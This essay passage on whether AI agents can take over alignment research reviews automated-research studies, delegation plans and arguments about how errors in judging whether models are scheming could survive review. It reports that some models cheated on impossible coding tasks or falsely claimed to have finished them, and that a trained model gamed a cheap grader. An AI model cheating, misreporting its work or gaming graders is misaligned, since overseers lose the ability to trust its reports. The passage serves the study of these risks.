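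The benefit was less clear in the Petri audits. On power seeking, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one. On sycophancy, it did worse than the ordinary method and hardly better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score. The novel method may have relied on some feature of the benchmarks that real conversations lack. The benchmark gain on sycophancy could also be chance, since the run with a survey and no internet access reached 29.4 percent without any filter. Because there was only one filtered run per failure, the experiment shows that requiring novelty doesn't have to ruin a search, but not that it usually helps.

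### An earlier study in which variety helped

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study from 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a more open problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

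Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents were searching for new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether humans or machines have better ideas. The agents could also check their score on the test set as often as they liked, so the 0.97 somewhat overstates their performance.

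Some methods transferred better than others. The best one also worked on judging mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they implemented it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

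Unlike in the ten-failures study, human direction helped a great deal. The researchers gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction and let the agents in a second team choose their own. The second team soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. The team given directions continued to try varied approaches, improved faster and ended with better results.

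The difference may have several causes. A vague direction leaves room to explore, while the human ideas in the ten-failures study were complete methods that an agent could try and then drop. When Wen and colleagues supplied specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the agents did much worse. The problems also differed. The literature already contained good methods for sycophancy, so converging on them did little harm, but the published methods for weak supervision recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Variety, and perhaps remote association, should matter more when the obvious approaches fail. However, each condition had only one team, so some of the difference could be luck.

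Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the earlier study. Four months later, the ten-failures study suggested that agents could work on familiar problems without people proposing directions. People still chose the problems and benchmarks in both studies.

Wen and colleagues describe a few of the agents' ideas as "alien", meaning that people would not have considered them. Their example, Overlap Density, keeps the half of the weak teacher's labels that best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance by checking whether similar examples have the same label. It recovered 0.75 of the gap. The combination may be unusual, but the parts are standard machine learning tools. Another idea applies a principle from information theory, that real structure is easier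 to compress than noise, by training first on the labels the teacher is most confident about and then on all of them. The procedure would be the same without information theory, which seems to be used mostly to explain it.

### Four projects without a score to climb

Agents do worse without a reliable score for whether an idea is working. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents take four machine-learning projects from an idea toward a finished paper, and three failed. The system formed each idea by combining two existing papers, and the researchers consulted the people who wrote those papers before going ahead.

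In one of the failures, the agent lost the original association while trying to make it work. The idea was to combine a planning method that searches through possible futures with a model that predicts uncertain ones. An expert called it a genuine gap in the research. But training was so slow that it completed less than 1 percent of its steps in an hour, and Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler standard method. The program then ran but no longer tested the original idea. The test environment was also so easy that the new method and the standard one both got nearly perfect results.

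In another project, the system proposed training a model to reproduce the features a vision system extracts from an image instead of every pixel. A researcher who worked on one of the source papers replied that this was "one of the first things" his team had tried, and that the approach can miss fine details needed for control. The project failed because of a more basic mistake in the plan, which assumed a fixed set of training data for a method that has to collect its own. In the remaining failed project, on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, the coding agent kept reinstalling an outdated library.

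The failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the researchers tried only four ideas and the models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old. The tendency to swap a difficult idea for a familiar one may persist in newer agents, because the familiar one usually runs. The AARs were under the same pressure, but their benchmark scores showed them when a simple method wasn't good enough.

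Only the AI safety project succeeded. The system proposed that *semantic entropy*, which researchers use to detect hallucinations, might also detect jailbreaks. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It detected jailbreaks poorly, apparently because well-aligned models respond so consistently that there is little variation to measure. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer gave it a borderline score, noting that the method came from hallucination detection and that the paper's main originality was in showing the method's limits.

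## What the evidence means for plans to delegate alignment research

The agents in the ten-failures study were trying to raise a score. AI developers hope to have AI systems do most alignment research, including work that nobody knows how to score.

### The plans and their dates

In 2022 Jan Leike, of OpenAI's alignment team, suggested that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and aligned enough to help align more capable ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could also build an aligned system that matches the best human researchers. The second system is therefore no harder to build, and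 Carlsmith thinks it is much easier.

OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years, so its deadline would have been mid-2027.

OpenAI now has a broader goal and a later date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. It says it has already built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level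 planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. Pachocki still expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who summarizes his views in *An Alien Mind*.

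Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In announcing the ten-failures study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic gives the trend toward models training their successors as the reason to automate alignment research, since safety work would otherwise fall behind.

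Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises the plan as a hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves. If so, delegation has to supply a method, not just speed up one that people already have.

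### What has to be true for delegation to work

The argument for delegation rests on four premises:

1. Models can produce useful ideas about alignment.
2. People, perhaps with help from other models, can tell the good ideas from the bad ones.
3. People can trust the finished research, meaning that it has no serious errors they have missed.
4. The research will be ready before developers build systems that need it.

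Only the premise about producing ideas depends directly on remote association, and only if alignment needs distant ideas. The ten failures mostly didn't need them, since variations on published methods reduced all ten. But a distant idea also makes the other premises harder to satisfy, because there are few precedents to compare it with and a reviewer may not know both of the fields it connects.

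Leike defends the premise about judging ideas by arguing that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks", including alignment research, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2023. In his original proposal, he asked what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future model would look like.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. But a judge has to pick out the best idea, and one who predicts effectiveness as poorly as the Stanford reviewers (a correlation of 0.17) would choose an idea about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean from a set of 100, and about 0.8 above from a set of a million. A perfect judge with 100 ideas would therefore do far better than this judge with a million, so the plan depends more on improving the judge than on generating more ideas.

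### Three ways of checking research

Ideas are harder to judge in some kinds of research than in others. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement has improved, as in the ten-failures study. In "normal science", they run experiments or check the mathematics, and argue about what the results mean. In "conceptual research", they can only think about the idea and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, but he also includes parts of alignment research, such as working out what could go wrong with future systems, defining agency, and putting together an overall case that a system is safe.

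This division concerns how people check an idea, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observations. A remote association could belong to any of the three kinds.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. People have a good record of judging normal science, and alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists or physicists. They can look inside the model they study, change any part of it, and repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it. He is much less confident about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters still disagree about most of their big questions.

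### The missing-concepts objection

Some researchers think alignment is stuck because it lacks basic concepts. In a dialogue published in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined people who want to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus or understood orbits. They can't say how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth. More powerful engines and more test launches won't help them, because they don't yet understand what they are trying to do.

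Plans to delegate alignment research could fail if models mostly recombine existing work, because the ideas alignment still needs may not be found in any combination of existing papers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made the related point that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up, even if AI speeds up the rest.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. When models tried to reach the ideas of papers they hadn't seen, most of the hints they needed supplied missing concepts. The agents in the ten-failures study also stayed close to published methods unless a filter forced them away.

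One reply is that research seldom depends on new concepts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, people make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are now very good at this kind of work. But the argument is about making AI more capable, where people can usually measure whether a change has helped. They can therefore make progress without understanding why it helped, just as Yudkowsky's rocket builders could have improved their engines.

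Another reply is that models have since found surprising connections in mathematics, including the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This is good evidence against the view that models can only make obvious combinations. It is weaker evidence that they can supply missing concepts, because Erdős had stated his problem precisely in 1946, so a mathematician who found the right tool would know what to do with it. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for a superintelligence to be aligned. Models might be good at writing such definitions too, but solving well-defined problems doesn't show this.

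Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take new concepts and theories that nobody can test at the time. But he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an automated alignment researcher without those concepts and theories, mainly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which wouldn't require its builders to make many discoveries in physics first. The automated researcher could then look for the missing concepts.

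That seems a reasonable answer to the claim that delegation can't begin, but it leaves open the harder question of how anyone would know that the automated researcher had found the right concepts.

### How errors could survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that delegating alignment research to agents could fail even if the agents don't try to sabotage it. They imagine developers building a series of agents. Each agent helps people study the next one and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. An agent could sabotage this process, or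 people and agents could fail to find a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a third kind of failure, in which everyone wrongly believes they have succeeded.

A task is "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people seldom get it wrong. A task is "hard to supervise" if people's judgment of the answer is systematically flawed. The history of science has many examples of such flawed judgment, such as most nineteenth-century physicists' belief that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although no experiment had detected it.

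Alignment research has at least three important tasks of this kind. Researchers can't put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much that reveals. They have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. They also have to decide which research directions are worth pursuing and whether they have neglected any.

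Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce far more research than people do, so reviewers have to hurry. Some of their arguments may also rest on concepts that people can't follow.

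Current models already produce misleading work. According to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. Reviewers can catch many of these errors fairly easily by running the code, but they have no such test for an argument about how a future system will behave.

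Physicists eventually gave up the aether because better experiments and theories exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, since the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system. This is less of a problem today, when developers can usually survive a model's failures and learn from them. It becomes serious with the first system whose failure they couldn't undo, and they may not know in advance which system that is.

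### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if each paper is sound on its own, people can misjudge the combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but may be quite weak evidence if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave.

As a made-up example, suppose that the new agent is equally likely to be scheming or not before anyone studies it, that a safe agent passes every test, and that a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten tests about once in a thousand times, so an agent that passes them all has about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming.

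Now suppose there is a probability *a* that the theory behind the tests is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes all of them. After *n* passed tests,

chance of scheming = *L* / (1 + *L*), where *L* = *a* + (1 − *a*) / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

If *a* is 10 percent, the chance of scheming after ten passed tests is about 9 percent, which is more than 90 times as high. Another thousand tests of the same kind would hardly lower that chance. Only a test that doesn't depend on the theory would help, and someone would first have to think of one.

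Agents may make this problem worse, because copies of one model share weights and training. In the ten-failures study, most teams of agents did settle on one kind of method, and even models from different companies often invent similar concepts when they combine the same two ideas. Remote association could therefore be useful for checking research as well as producing it, since a test from a distant field is less likely to share the assumptions of existing tests.

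But human researchers also share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether agents share more. Their paper is an argument about what could go wrong, with very little evidence about how often it would.

They see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't. The other is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, for example by having two models debate a question. Most such methods split a hard question into easier ones. This works well for a deductive argument, because finding one false step is enough to reject it, but less well for ten uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

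Carlsmith is more hopeful because people can test these remedies by experiment. Researchers could, for example, remove recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, reach the same results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them. Automated researchers could run a huge number of such experiments, which could help people judge the conceptual work that comes later.

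Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar tests, so the two sides mainly disagree about how far the results would generalize. In every such test, somebody already knows the answer. A method that helps a physicist judge string theory might also help people judge a claim about superintelligence, but there would be no expert to confirm that it did.

### A surprising proof and a surprising safety argument

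The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a surprising connection, but readers could verify it by checking each step, without trusting the model or finding the connection plausible. A computer can also check the steps once somebody has written the proof in a formal language. A failed proof wastes some computing time and the checker's effort.

Suppose an agent makes an equally surprising connection about a training method. It proposes adding random noise to a model's weights throughout training, and claims that no hidden goal could survive this. It compares a hidden goal to a message that the model has to carry from each stage of training to the next. It argues that, according to communication theory, noise destroys a message unless the sender repeats enough of it, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping spare copies of a hidden goal.

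The analogy between a hidden goal and an unprotected message is structural, and might impress a reviewer. A proof checker could confirm the theorem about noisy messages, but not that the analogy holds. Networks often store the same information in several places, which might protect the goal. The goal might also help the model with its ordinary tasks, in which case training would keep repairing it.

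Researchers could test the method by planting hidden goals in 50 small models. Even if the noise removed all 50, a failure rate of up to about 6 percent on planted goals would still be plausible. The bigger uncertainty is whether planted goals in small models behave like a goal that a much more capable model developed by itself, and testing more planted goals cannot settle that. If the argument is wrong, the developers may find out only after they have deployed the system.

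Surprising ideas also make the same reviewers less reliable. If a fraction *p* of proposals are right, and reviewers accept all of these but also accept a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, then

chance that an accepted proposal is right = *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose reviewers accept every good proposal and wrongly accept 5 percent of bad ones. If half of all conventional proposals are right, 95 percent of the accepted ones will be right. If only one in a hundred remote associations is right, the figure falls to 17 percent. If a perfect proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is right, however unlikely it seemed. This is why models can search freely for remote associations in mathematics, and why success there is a poor guide to whether they could safely do the same in the conceptual parts of alignment.

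### Training a model to plan alignment experiments

Some alignment work lies between these extremes because an expert can judge it well but doesn't have time to judge much of it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to train a model for one such task. They collected about 360 alignment project proposals from two research training programs. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment.

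The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a detailed report on a plan and scored it. Training Haiku directly on these scores raised them by 18 points, but took on the order of 100,000 judgments, far more than human experts could provide. The researchers had to stop there because Haiku's outputs collapsed into repetition with more training.

They therefore had a copy of Haiku act as a cheaper grader and used the expert to keep it honest:

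1. Haiku trains on the cheap grader's scores.
2. The expert writes feedback on some of Haiku's latest plans.
3. The researchers use this feedback to improve the cheap grader, and training continues.

When the grader was fine-tuned on the expert's full written feedback, Haiku made the whole 18-point gain with a tenth as many expert judgments. When the grader only had a marking guide based on that feedback in its prompt, Haiku made about 35 percent of the gain, no better than with the original prompt. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without its reasons, were much less robust.

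The experiment also shows, on a small scale, Bowkis and colleagues' worry about human approval. When Haiku trained on the unimproved grader, the expert's scores for its plans rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, because Haiku was learning to get higher scores from the grader instead of writing better plans. Ye and Benton could see this and stop it because they had a better judge to consult, which nobody has in research that is hard to supervise.

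A high score also means only that Opus 4.5 rated the plan well. Nobody ran the experiments, and the Stanford studies showed that ratings of a model's ideas can drop a lot once people carry them out. People also supplied the research ideas, so although the method might help a model design experiments, the study doesn't test whether it would help a model find a distant idea. The repetition that appeared with further training suggests that too much training could make a model worse at finding one.

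### Research taste in the forecasts

Forecasts of AI-driven research often separate *research taste* from the rest of the work. Taste means knowing which problems matter, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. It corresponds roughly to selecting ideas, as opposed to finding or relating them, and includes choosing research directions, which Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

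Anthropic calls taste an area where people still have an advantage, and says it is unclear whether current training methods can teach it. Its researchers tried to measure one part of taste, choosing what to do next. They found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the colleague's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better answer 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

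Models are clearly improving on this measure, but the researchers chose moments when the person had made a mistake, so a score above 50 percent doesn't mean that models have better taste than people. The test also covers only the next step in a project, not the choice of project, where a remote association would usually matter most.

Anthropic's forecast doesn't depend on models acquiring taste. Its researchers suggest that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so progress would speed up greatly if models did everything else. The standard formula for this kind of speed-up is

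speed-up = 1 / (*d* + (1 − *d*) / *s*)

where *d* is the share of the work that people still do and *s* is how much faster models do the rest. If people keep 5 percent of the work and models do the rest ten times as fast, research goes about seven times as fast. It can never go more than 20 times as fast, however good the models become. OpenAI makes the same point in words, noting that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress.

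The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a less confident forecast, in which progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

The share of work that needs human judgment is probably larger in alignment research than in capabilities research, where benchmarks can settle more of the questions. If people had to do half of the alignment work, then by the formula it could never go more than twice as fast. Models without taste could then speed up capabilities research many times over while hardly speeding up alignment research. So the premise that alignment research will be ready in time doesn't follow from forecasts that AI research as a whole will accelerate. If models acquire taste for capabilities research first, those forecasts are a reason to doubt the premise.
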